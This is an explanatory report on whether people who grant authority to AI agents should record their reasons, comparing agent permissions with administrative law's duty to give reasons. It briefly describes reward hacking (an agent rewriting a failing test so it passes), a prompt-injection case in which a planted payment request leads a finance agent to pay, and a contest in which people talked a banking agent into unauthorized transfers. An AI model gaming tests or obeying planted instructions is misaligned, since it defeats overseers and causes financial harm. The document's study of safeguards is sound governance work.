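# Requiring Stated Reasons for Permissions Granted to Autonomous AI Systems

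## AI agents, permissions and the duty to give reasons

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, with little or no step-by-step human direction. A chatbot can draft an email for its user to send, while an agent can also send the email, issue a refund, change a configuration file or rewrite a database. Somebody has to permit each of these actions, usually through a setting or a password, and can do so without giving a reason.

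In the United States and many other countries, a government body must often explain its decisions publicly, in terms that a court can check. People who give authority to AI agents could have a similar duty. A decision to give an agent authority is a grant, and the person or body that makes the grant and answers for it is the grantor. The grantor would have to record why they made the grant on the terms they did, and this recorded explanation is the stated reason. A reviewer is anyone who checks the stated reason and can act on a bad one.

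### How an agent gets authority

The language model at the core of an agent produces only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers give the model descriptions of tools, such as a database query or a payment service. The model writes a structured request to use a tool, a host program carries out the request, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. An agent's authority therefore depends on what the host program will execute and what the system at the other end will accept. The paper cites a count of 177,436 such tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of them take actions.

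The most familiar way to give an agent authority is through a credential, which is data that a system accepts as proof that the holder is allowed access. The crudest kind is an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it, so the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from a thief. OAuth, a standard for giving one application limited access to a person's account in another, allows narrower permissions. An OAuth token can have an expiry time and a scope, such as permission to send email, but such a scope doesn't specify which recipients or what task the user had in mind.

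The choice of tools matters as much as the credential. An agent that can only read a calendar today may get email and payment tools next month, which expands its powers without any change to its code. If a tool can spend money, the grantor can cap the amount per purchase or in total. Approval settings determine which actions wait for a person's consent. Surapani and colleagues suggest allowing low-risk reads with a log entry and holding payments, deletions, permission changes and software deployments for a human decision. These settings are hard to calibrate because people who get too many requests approve them mechanically or tick "remember my approval", and ticking that box can grant much more than anyone intended.

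Agents also pass authority to one another. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give the example of a coding agent that hands part of a developer's job to a second agent that handles support tickets. They want every handover to narrow the authority and to carry conditions, such as an expiry after ten seconds. Surapani and colleagues describe one way these limits can be lost in practice. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, but an outsider has planted a payment request in one of the messages. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, although no one in the company decided that an agent with a reading task could move money.

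### A two-week database migration

A hypothetical company sells reservation software to hotels. Its production database, which holds the hotels' live bookings, stores arrival times without a time zone, and the company wants to move all the data to a new layout that includes one. The head of engineering gives a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, two weeks to do the job. The agent gets a login that lets it read, write and restructure the production database's tables and that expires at the end of the fourteenth day. It may spend up to $2,000 on cloud computing and may start a second agent, with read-only access, to write tests. It needs an engineer's approval before it deletes a table.

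The head of engineering is the grantor. The grant is a standing permission, which stays in force over many actions until it expires or someone withdraws it. One decision on the first day covers tens of thousands of changes, most of which no person will look at beforehand. If that decision was a mistake, the approval step will catch only the deletions.

### Four kinds of record

Suppose that on the fifth day several hotels find their guests' arrival times have moved by an hour. An investigator at the company might look for any of four records, which are easy to confuse with one another.

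| Record | Where it comes from | Entry in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action log | The systems in which the agent acts | Day 5, 09:14: converted the arrival times of 2.1 million reservations |
| Policy rule | Whoever sets the limits | The migration agent may read, write and restructure production tables until the end of day 14 |
| Agent's explanation | The agent | Converted the times in three batches, because a single update would have locked the table |
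| Stated reason | The grantor | Bookings arrive around the clock, so a converted copy would be out of date before the switch; the agent has to work on the live tables |

With a good action log, the investigator can find the command that moved the times, but even a perfect log would not show why the agent was working on live tables. The security literature is mostly about the log. Surapani and colleagues count it as an audit failure if nobody can trace an action back to a human sponsor, a policy, a scope and a decision. A company could fully meet this demanding standard and still have no record of why the sponsor thought the decision wise.

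An organization can have a policy on what an AI agent may do without enforcing it. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said their organization had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access, but only about 51% said it checks access against the policy in real time (Campus Technology, *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools*, 2026). Even perfect enforcement would not supply a reason for the rules being enforced. Ibrahim and Li want a system to permit an action only when it is "explicitly justified by bounded delegation and valid scope". "Justified" here means that the action falls within a rule, which does not show that the rule was a good idea.

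People probably mistake the agent's own explanation for a stated reason more often than any other record, since it is written in full sentences and contains the word "because". It explains the choices the agent made while using the permission. The coding agent may explain its three batches accurately and in detail, but it did not decide to give itself the login.

Only the grantor can supply the reason for a permission, and a duty to give reasons would require the grantor to record it. Good security practice already includes something similar. Surapani and colleagues recommend that a company registering a new agent record its owner, its permitted tools and a "business purpose". But a purpose is less than a reason, because it does not explain why the agent needs a particular level of access. "Migrate the reservations database" would fit a grant of read-only access to a copy just as well as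 a grant of full control over the live tables.

### How much authority companies hand over

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), published in October 2026 by the security news site Help Net Security, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems reach data and other systems, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

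Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, attributes the survey, which covered 10 markets, to the security company Illumio. The article names no other sponsor, so Illumio probably paid for the work. Illumio has a stake in the result because it sells microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio named Forrester leader & customer favourite*, reported that the research firm Forrester had ranked it first among ten suppliers. Illumio concludes from its survey that businesses should limit what AI systems can reach, which is roughly what its product does.

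That is a reason to treat the figures with some care, but not to discard them. The 70% figure counts organizations, so a firm that handed over one routine sign-off may count as much as one that handed over fifty. The 49% figure is harder to explain by the sponsor's interest alone, because respondents were admitting a weakness of their own. Some of the smaller figures bear more directly on granting permissions. In Lagonsin's account, 29% of respondents were comfortable letting AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% were comfortable letting it grant or revoke access permissions. At the companies of that 26%, an AI system could come to grant permissions itself. Only a quarter of respondents named explicitly defined permitted actions among their two main controls.

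Other evidence points toward more caution. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two waves of a VentureBeat survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% either allowed certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone or were building toward that within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. A 19-point drop in a month is suspiciously fast, and a change in who answered may explain some of it. The two surveys are also compatible, since companies can hand over more than they did last year while becoming warier about live systems. Even at 56%, the hotel company's grant would be ordinary.

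None of these numbers measures whether anybody wrote down why the agents got their authority. A remark by Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president whom Zorz interviewed, suggests that organizations often grant permissions before thinking them through. Nandakumara said that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. So organizations plan to tighten the permissions once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

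### What administrative law is

Administrative law governs what government agencies may do and how they must do it. Legislatures cannot write every technical rule, so they create specialist agencies to write some of them. The US Congress, for example, told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air pollution limits that protect public health, and left the numbers to the agency. People harmed by a rule can often challenge it in court. Judges then have to decide whether the rule stands, though they know much less about air chemistry than the agency's staff do.

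In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) dates the modern American version of this arrangement to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads. He describes a dilemma that has persisted ever since. Government needs expertise to handle complicated technology, but the more expert it becomes, the less the courts, Congress and the public can follow what it does. During the Supreme Court's deliberations over a 1984 pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." On Caputo's account, the law has responded by moving authority between agencies and their overseers, forcing agencies to disclose information, and requiring them to give reasons for their decisions on the basis of a written record.

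The central statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which sets general rules for federal agencies. To make a regulation, an agency must normally publish a proposal, invite and consider public comments, and then issue the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose. The Act has separate procedures for deciding individual cases. It also lets courts set aside agency actions on several grounds, including that they are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Courts developed hard-look review from those two words to test whether an agency considered the evidence and adequately explained its choice.

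This law is changing quickly. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026, it ended a ninety-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Both rulings concern who has final authority, and agencies still have to explain their decisions. The Act binds only federal agencies, so the hotel company owes nobody an explanation under it. The Act is useful for thinking about AI agents because it offers eighty years of experience with a duty to give reasons, including the ways in which that duty goes wrong.

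### Two problems that agencies and AI share

In the short workshop paper *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) argues that the people who oversee government agencies and the people who oversee AI face the same two difficulties, which is a reason to apply experience with agencies to software. The first is "information asymmetry", meaning that the delegate has more information about the work than the overseer does. The second is "preference divergence", meaning that the delegate's aims may differ from the overseer's. An agency, for example, can drift from its public purpose because the industry it regulates has won it over or because of internal pressures.

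Either difficulty would be manageable alone. An ignorant overseer could trust a delegate who shared the same aims, and an overseer who understood everything could catch a delegate who did not. When both difficulties are present, Congress and the courts lose the benefit of delegating if they intervene in every technical choice, but if they stay out, the agency may pursue its own aims. Caputo argues that procedural rules can make up for some of the missing knowledge. A judge who cannot tell whether a pollution limit is correct can still check whether the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. The reasons must be the true ones, and courts reject post hoc rationalizations, which are justifications the agency first offers after the decision. Caputo would place similar demands on AI systems, and thinks that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings might eventually give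 overseers a better guarantee than they have ever had with human officials.

Caputo examines the delegation of decisions about AI governance to AI systems, such as choosing the risk level at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation, assigning the people who probe a model for weaknesses, and rationing computing power among users. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and grants that administrative law is a poor fit for many problems in AI governance. Applying the analysis to a database login extends it further, so the two difficulties need checking again.

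The knowledge problem also arises with AI agents, but the cause is the volume of their work. The head of engineering could understand any single change that the coding agent makes, but could not read tens of thousands of them in two weeks. The analogy is more doubtful for divergent preferences, because a coding agent has no career to protect and no friends in industry. Surapani and colleagues assume that the models are unreliable, not malicious, but they do point to research on reward hacking, in which an AI system satisfies the measured objective while defeating the intended one. A coding agent would do this if it made a failing test pass by rewriting the test. Reward hacking and the risk of planted instructions together put the overseer in much the same position as if the agent had aims of its own.

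The head of engineering can also cancel an AI agent's login in seconds, whereas Congress usually has to pass a law to take power back from a government agency. Quick withdrawal could serve some of the purposes that stated reasons serve in government, which counts against copying all of the legal requirements. But it helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and about half of the organizations in Illumio's survey could not audit everything their agents did.

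The comparison doesn't settle whether the grantor of a permission must give reasons. In Caputo's version, the AI system takes the place of the agency, so it has to give the reasons. The grantor is closer to Congress, which delegates. Yet the same two difficulties arise between the grantor and the reviewer. The head of engineering knows far more about the migration than the company's security team does, and has a deadline that the team doesn't. Without a written reason to examine, the security team can block the grant without understanding it, or go along with it, as Justice Stevens did.

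## Who owes the reasons: the one who grants authority or the one who uses it

If granting a permission to an AI is like Congress delegating authority to an agency, American law gives little support for requiring the grantor to explain anything. Congress rarely has to justify delegating authority, while the agencies do most of the explaining. A company that copied this arrangement would have the coding agent write the reasons and would ask the head of engineering only for clear instructions.

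### What Congress owes when it delegates

The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and the courts don't let Congress pass it on. Congress may still let an agency decide how to carry out a law if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from a 1928 case, and the Supreme Court upheld the standard again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress must make clear what general policy the agency has to pursue and where the agency's authority ends. Courts also ask whether a judge or a member of the public could tell if the agency had followed the law. Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power, so a matter that affects the whole economy requires closer direction than the definition of a country grain elevator.

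The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay a share of their revenue into it, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) resets the share every quarter. In early 2022 it was 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, because the statute set neither a rate nor a cap. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, found that the statute gave the FCC enough guidance by requiring the payments to be "sufficient". The FCC must raise what the programs need and no more, and the statute describes whom the programs serve and which services qualify.

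Kagan also thought a numerical limit was the wrong thing to look for. The challengers' test would have passed any revenue statute with such a limit, even one that left the agency with boundless power in practice, and failed any statute without one, however tight its other constraints. AI permissions often include many numerical limits. The coding agent's fourteen days and $2,000 are real limits, but nobody could tell from them what the agent is supposed to do in the database.

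The standard is easy to meet. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and counts only two times the Court struck down a statute under it, both in 1935. An intelligible principle is also an instruction to the delegate rather than a reason, so Congress can supply one without explaining why it chose this agency or left the rate open. "Move all the reservations to the new layout within fourteen days and delete no table without approval" would qualify as an intelligible principle for the coding agent, even though it explains nothing about the live tables.

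There are decent grounds for not requiring Congress to give reasons when it grants authority. Its members debate in public and answer to voters, and several hundred of them may support the same bill for different reasons, so it is unclear whose reasons would count. A head of engineering who grants permissions to an AI system is in a position much like that of Congress, but is one person who decides in private and faces no election, so these grounds don't excuse them from giving reasons.

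### What the Act requires of agencies

The Administrative Procedure Act puts the duty to give reasons on the delegates, and the duty grows as the procedure becomes more formal. Section 553(c), in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires a "concise general statement" of a new regulation's basis and purpose. Litigation has led agencies to write much longer statements. Caputo mentions a 200-page preamble to a rule that changed one number in the national limit on fine particles in the air. An agency with good cause to skip the public comments may do so, but it must briefly state its reasons in the rule.

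These rulemaking procedures do not apply to some subjects, including agency management and personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, lists these exceptions in its guide to the statute, *Administrative Procedure Act*. If a federal agency wrote a general rule about which of its own programs could alter its databases, it would probably count the rule as management. Courts read the exceptions narrowly, and Congress did not mean them to discourage agencies from consulting the public. Still, the management exception makes the Act an awkward model for a company's internal permissions, which closely resemble the matters Congress left out.

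Section 557(c), at the formal end, applies when a statute requires a hearing on a record. The Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act* requires the agency to state its findings and conclusions, with the reasons or basis for them, on every material issue of fact, law or discretion. The record must also show how the agency ruled on each finding the parties proposed and each exception they raised. This procedure suits a dispute with lawyers on both sides, but it is too elaborate for issuing database logins.

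In most decisions about individuals, an official answers a request, such as one for a permit, a refund or a correction to a military record, without issuing a regulation or holding a formal hearing. Section 555(e), also in the National Archives text, requires an agency that denies all or part of a written request to give prompt notice, with "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency can leave out the grounds if it is affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory.

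ACUS's *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023) says the brief statement required by section 555(e) need only tell the applicant the general basis of the refusal. It contrasts this with *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), which concerned a letter from the Secretary of Labor explaining a decision to a union member. The Supreme Court thought the letter might qualify as a brief statement under section 555(e), but found that it was not the "statement of reasons" required by a labor statute. That statement had to include both the grounds for the decision and the essential facts behind them, so that a court could determine whether the Secretary had decided for an impermissible reason or for no reason at all.

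### Refusals come with grounds, approvals often don't

Section 555(e) applies only to denials, so an agency can approve an application without giving reasons. This is sensible when only the agency and the applicant are affected, because the applicant has nothing to complain about. China's licensing law is similar. In *Case 2* (Zußner, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lawyers from several countries analyze an invented dispute over a kiosk license, and Xixin Wang explains that a Chinese authority must give reasons when it refuses a license. Wang cites a 2021 ruling against a city bureau in a dispute over a gas business license. The bureau had stressed that liquefied petroleum gas is flammable, explosive and toxic, but it had produced no evidence that the application failed the legal conditions.

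For AI permissions, a duty to explain only refusals is nearly the reverse of what is needed. An agent that is granted a login can shift 2.1 million arrival times in the database before anyone looks, whereas refusing the login leaves the data unchanged. A company that copied section 555(e) unaltered would record its reasons for every refusal but have no record of why it approved the grants that caused trouble.

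American law makes up for some of this through third parties. If an outsider objects to an approval and the agency dismisses the objection, that dismissal counts as a denial, and the outsider can ask for the grounds. ACUS cites *Butte County v. Hogen* (2010), in which a federal appeals court required an official to explain the summary rejection of a county's objection about an Indian tribe's historical connection to a piece of land. People harmed by an approval can also challenge the approval itself as arbitrary or capricious, and an agency that has explained nothing will lose that challenge whichever way it decided. A factory's neighbors can therefore force the agency to defend the factory's permit. For some federal permits, the agency must also prepare an environmental statement.

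Some agencies involve outsiders earlier. The Federal Aviation Administration receives 400 to 500 requests a year for exemptions from its aircraft safety rules, not counting thousands about drones. According to ACUS, it posts the requests on a public website and invites comments.

All of this depends on outsiders who know about the decision and can contest it. The hotels are in roughly the county's position, since they bear the consequences if the migration goes wrong, but they don't know that the coding agent has a login and have nowhere to object. An agency explains its approvals partly because somebody may sue. Nobody will sue over a company's internal approval, at least not until after the damage, so the duty to give reasons has to come with the approval from the start.

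The Act also makes permissions harder to withdraw than to give. ACUS notes that it defines a license to include any "form of permission". Before withdrawing a license, an agency must normally tell the holder in writing which facts are at issue and allow a chance to put things right, except when the violation is willful or when public health, interest or safety requires faster action. These protections make sense for a person who has built a business on the license, but the coding agent has no such stake in its login. People who depend on the agent's work might want some warning, but the company has good reason to make withdrawal the easier step and let the security team cancel the login first and explain later.

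### Europe puts the duty on both sides

European Union law requires reasons both from bodies that grant authority and from bodies that use it. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's legal acts, including legislation and individual decisions, to state the reasons on which they are based. An EU regulation therefore opens with a long series of recitals explaining why the legislature adopted it, even when the regulation delegates power to another body. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the administration's duty to give reasons for its decisions in the right to good administration. Neither article limits the duty to refusals. However, EU courts require much less of the reasons for general legislation than of those for a decision about a named person.

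EU law also appears to require an authority to explain a decision it bases on an AI program's opinion. In the kiosk dispute, a Ms Tramp applies for a license to sell newspapers and maps, an AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses because a license "would be contrary to the public interest". Leonardo Parona, who wrote the EU part of Zußner and Wang's article, thinks this refusal would breach both provisions. The duty to give reasons exists so that the person affected can judge whether the decision is unlawful and worth challenging. EU courts don't expect an authority to address every detail of fact and law, but Parona doubts that citing an unintelligible AI opinion would meet even that relaxed standard.

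In Parona's analysis, the public authority that relied on the AI owes the reasons. This gives some support for keeping the duty on people, but it doesn't directly support putting it on the grantor of a permission, because the authority in the story used the program's advice and gave the program no power to act.

### Rules that already make AI users write things down

The closest existing model for a grantor's duty is probably M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that governs how federal agencies use AI. Its stricter requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight, among other safeguards. Four documents record the choices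 people make during this process.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Reasons or facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding that a use on OMB's high-impact list is not really high-impact | An agency official | The agency's chief AI officer, OMB on request, and the public in summary | Reasons |
| Waiver of a safeguard | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the task | OMB within 30 days, and the public in summary | Reasons, with evidence |
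| Impact assessment | The agency | An independent reviewer inside the agency, and the official who accepts the risk | Both |
| Certificate for a small, short pilot | The chief AI officer | Whoever keeps the agency's central list | Neither, beyond the approval |

Waivers have the strictest requirements. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find, based on a risk assessment of the specific system and setting, that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must also certify every year that the waiver is still valid. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, OMB kept the waiver process from the Biden administration's rules and added an explicit requirement to disclose waivers publicly.

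The impact assessment is closer to what a grantor would write. It must cover the AI's purpose, the benefit the agency expects over its existing processes, how using it and not using it would each affect the public, and the costs. A reviewer who did not help develop the AI adds comments, and then a named official signs to accept the risk.

But the memorandum covers "use cases", which are broader than permissions. An agency could thoroughly assess a use called "database maintenance" without ever asking why the AI needed to write to live tables when a copy might have been enough. OMB also keeps this process separate from agencies' older process for authorizing information systems, so the official who accepts the risk may not be the one who decides what the AI can access.

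Agencies had 365 days from the memorandum's issue, until April 3, 2026, to document their safeguards, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Caputo reports that the latest federal inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies classed 445, about one in eight, as high-impact. In August, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that the government's personnel office considered some hiring uses, such as support for evaluating applicants, to be probably outside the high-impact category. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for pre-employment screening or hiring decisions. The personnel office may well be right, since a tool can assist an evaluation without being a principal basis for it. But an agency that can avoid the safeguards by classifying a tool differently has a motive to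 do so, and the written finding lets others check the classification.

An agency couldn't count on its ordinary files to contain any missing information. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* advises that using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether prompts, outputs and audit trails qualify depends on how the agency uses them, for instance whether it relies on them to make decisions.

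The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, spreads the duty to document more widely. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders that use AI to score borrowers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The organization deploying the system describes how and for how long it will use it, who might be harmed and how people will oversee it, and then notifies the regulator of the results. These are mostly facts and forecasts, and the organization does not have to say why it chose to give the system this role. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and deployers must keep those logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems. Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons, because it entitles a person affected by certain decisions to an explanation of the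 part the AI played. But Parona doubts that it would help Ms Tramp, whose kiosk license is unlikely to count as a high-risk matter, and a hotel database seems no more likely to count.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists individually, so a deployer should check the current timetable.

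Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, advises organizations to assess the risks of a use in advance, limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy accordingly, divide responsibility clearly among the people involved, and set points at which a person must approve an action. This advice is for those who grant authority, and it covers the choices that a stated reason would explain. The framework is voluntary. An organization that follows it will probably write down some of its reasoning, but outsiders have no right to see it.

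Apart from the EU's general duty, most of these rules require reasons when someone departs from a default. An agency must give reasons when it refuses a request, skips public comment or waives a safeguard. Who must explain an AI permission may therefore depend on what access the agent has by default. If software normally gets whatever access it requests, the security team would have to explain its refusals. Good security practice is to start with no access, so every grant is a departure from the default and the grantor must explain it.

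### The grantor, the agent or both

The argument for putting the duty on the agent is that only the agent was present for each of its choices, and a person reconstructing them from a log may guess wrong. Even Caputo, who would have AI systems give reasons as agencies do, reserves some decisions for people. In his example of an AI that assigns the people who test a model for weaknesses, a person would have to approve any very large shift in assignments. Where the AI proposes a risk threshold, an accountable human might still make the final choice.

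An agent can't be held accountable for a bad permission, though, so a reviewer who found the agent's explanation inadequate would have to find the person who granted the permission. An AI's written reasons also may not be why it acted, a problem that needs separate treatment.

Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to stay within what a person delegated and to be open to challenge afterwards. In their scheme, authority passes from the user to the organization that deploys the agent, then to the main agent and any helpers it starts. They don't treat the main agent as an inherently trusted decision-maker. This supports requiring reasons from whoever grants the authority. One explanation from the grantor on the first day also covers tens of thousands of actions, and it comes early enough to prevent them.

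Assigning responsibility for reasons is harder when an agent's authority comes from more than one grantor. An organization may give an agent tools that the employee instructing it has no right to use. If the agent then reads the payroll, the employee can explain the instruction, but only the organization can explain why the agent had access to the payroll. The organization and the employee should each answer for the terms they set.

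The FCC case also applies to longer chains of delegation. The FCC relies on a private company to project the fund's expenses and add up the carriers' revenue estimates. A lower court had worried that two layers of delegation would obscure who was responsible for the amounts that carriers pay. The Supreme Court was satisfied that the FCC remained the final authority because it appoints the company's board, approves its budget, and reviews and can revise its figures. One weakness is that the published rate takes effect if the FCC does nothing for fourteen days, so a busy official could let it through unread. Still, the same principle fits agents that start other agents. A helper agent doesn't need a grantor of its own as long as a person has fixed its limits and can overrule it.

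It seems right that both should owe reasons, with the person who grants authority explaining the grant and the agent explaining how it used that authority. Caputo's later article distinguishes between two things outsiders need to understand about a government decision, the reasoning behind it and which official or institution is responsible. An agent can do much to explain the reasoning behind its own actions, but it can't take over responsibility for the decision to grant it authority.

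At the hotel company, the head of engineering would write the reason for the login and the security team would read it. The coding agent could supply facts for it, such as how many bookings arrive each hour, but the head of engineering would sign it. The same reason would cover the second agent, whose read-only access is one of the terms of the grant. An engineer who approves the deletion of a table is also making a small grant and should add a line explaining it. The agent would explain its batches and anything it did that wasn't in the plan. If the security team turned the request down, it would owe the head of engineering a brief statement of grounds, much as a federal agency does when it denies a request.

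Deciding who owes the reasons is harder if an AI system grants the permissions, as some respondents in Illumio's survey would allow. Like the FCC, the system would have authority from above and its own decisions to explain, so it should record its reasons for each permission it grants. The person at the company who let the system grant permissions also owes a reason for that decision, and the system's explanations can't replace it.

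## What the record of a grant must contain

A reason is worth recording only if it gives a reviewer something to check. "Needed for the migration" does not, because a grantor could write it next to almost any permission. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, the Supreme Court wanted both the grounds for a decision and the essential facts behind them, and that is a sensible minimum for permissions too. The record should also connect the facts to the terms by explaining why the agent needs this much access for this long and why less would not be enough. Engineers and lawyers have recently published several designs for recording what AI systems may do, but most of the engineers' designs record the terms of a permission in great detail and leave out the explanation.

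### Recording which rule applied

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, describes the Open Agent Passport, which checks every action before an agent takes it. When the agent tries to use a tool, software outside the language model pauses it and evaluates a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, with its parameters and context. P is the agent's passport, a signed credential that lists what the agent may do and its limits, such as $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. Π is a policy, a set of written rules for one kind of action, such as refunds. D is the decision to allow the call, deny it or escalate it to a person. L is a signed log entry that records the agent, tool, parameters, decision and time.

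The software denies the call if the passport is inactive or doesn't list this kind of action, if no policy covers the action, or if nobody has verified the agent to the level the policy requires. It then checks the policy's rules and denies the call if the call breaks any of them. A call that passes these checks goes to a person if the passport requires approval, and otherwise proceeds. (The specification included this escalation to a person, but the working version didn't have it yet.) No AI takes part in the decision, so the same inputs always produce the same result.

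A denial includes a field called "reason". In Uchibeke's example, the reason given is that a $500 payment exceeds a $100 limit. The user learns which rule stopped the payment, but not why somebody set the limit at $100. When the software allows a payment, the entry contains only a code meaning "allowed". The sample refund policy requires a reason code with each request, but the software only checks that the code is on an approved list. The agent supplies the code itself, so it could use any code on the list for a mistaken refund.

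Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, tested the system in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one. The restrictive policy gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, so that result is not surprising. Under the permissive policy, the software allowed 581 of the 586 requests that reached it, correctly applying its rules. If this had happened at a real bank, an investigator would have found hundreds of valid, signed entries but no explanation of why anyone had chosen such a loose policy.

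### Recording who approved

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, does not include a reason in its definition of a grant or an approval. Published record formats also leave out the reason. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with spatial data, records the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence the approver viewed and the version of the plan they approved. This is a good list, and the entry for evidence is unusual, but a reviewer could tell only that the approver had the test results open, not what in them was convincing. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) puts a definition of the task into the agent's credential, next to its scope and expiry, so the credential records a purpose but not the reason for the grant.

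The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. A draft from the IETF (2026) lists seven things that records of an agent's activity must contain:

- the agent's identity
- the person or system it acts for
- the resource or tool
- the action it requested and the decision
- the time and an identifier for the request
- any information about risk that influenced the decision
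- any later withdrawal of access, with its cause

The draft therefore requires a cause for revoking access but no reason for granting it, much as section 555(e) requires federal agencies to explain only their refusals. The status page for the IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* lists the draft as adopted by a working group and replaced by a newer version. A separate draft submitted to the IETF proposes linking each action to the user's intent as well as to the authorization. This would help an investigator, but a user's intent to get a job done doesn't explain why the agent was given the access either.

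Some agents record only part of what the approver saw. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined the source code of eight agents to learn how they store a user's approval for reuse. In one case, a user approves a particular use of chmod, a command that changes who may use a file, and the agent stores a rule for chmod in general. The stored permission covers more than the user approved, and without a stated reason nobody can tell how much the user meant to allow.

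A promise to record "why" may also refer to the agent's explanation of its own choices, rather than the reason for granting it permission. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yijun Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail that would capture why the agent decided to act, but the sample code stores only the time, the session, the action, its stage and any error.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single log for the whole life of a language model, from its training data to incidents after release. Software writes many of the entries, such as test results and changes of settings. People write an entry when they approve a step, waive a safeguard or attest to something, for example that a dataset's license permits its use. Each human-written entry names the owner of the decision and records the reasons for it, the systems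 it covers, any conditions and the supporting documents.

The log also makes tampering visible. Each entry includes a hash, a short code that the program computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used in the next entry.

The format would need little change to cover permissions for agents. Ojewale and colleagues also published a small program that prompts people for these entries and lets an organization choose which fields to require. An organization can require a rationale, but the program cannot check whether the text explains anything.

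### The Justification Proof

That weakness is one reason to distrust written explanations altogether. He and Yu (2026) deliberately leave them out of the system in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, which gives agents no standing permissions for high-stakes changes. Instead, software compiles a "Justification Proof" for each change the agent proposes, and several independent checkers examine it. If enough of them approve, the agent gets a temporary login for that one change.

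The proof has five parts, which He and Yu write as JP = (M, S, Π, R, B). For an agent that wants to shut down a cloud server, they would contain the following:

- **M, the proposed change:** shut down this particular server.
- **S, the context:** what depends on the server, whether it is carrying traffic, who owns it, whether it has protected status and whether an incident is under way.
- **Π, the policy basis:** the rules that apply to destructive actions, with their version numbers.
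- **R, the risk assessment:** critical, for example, if other systems depend on the server. A higher risk requires more approvals.
- **B, the maximum boundary:** the most that any resulting login may allow. Here, that is shutting down this server within five minutes, provided a last check finds no active traffic.

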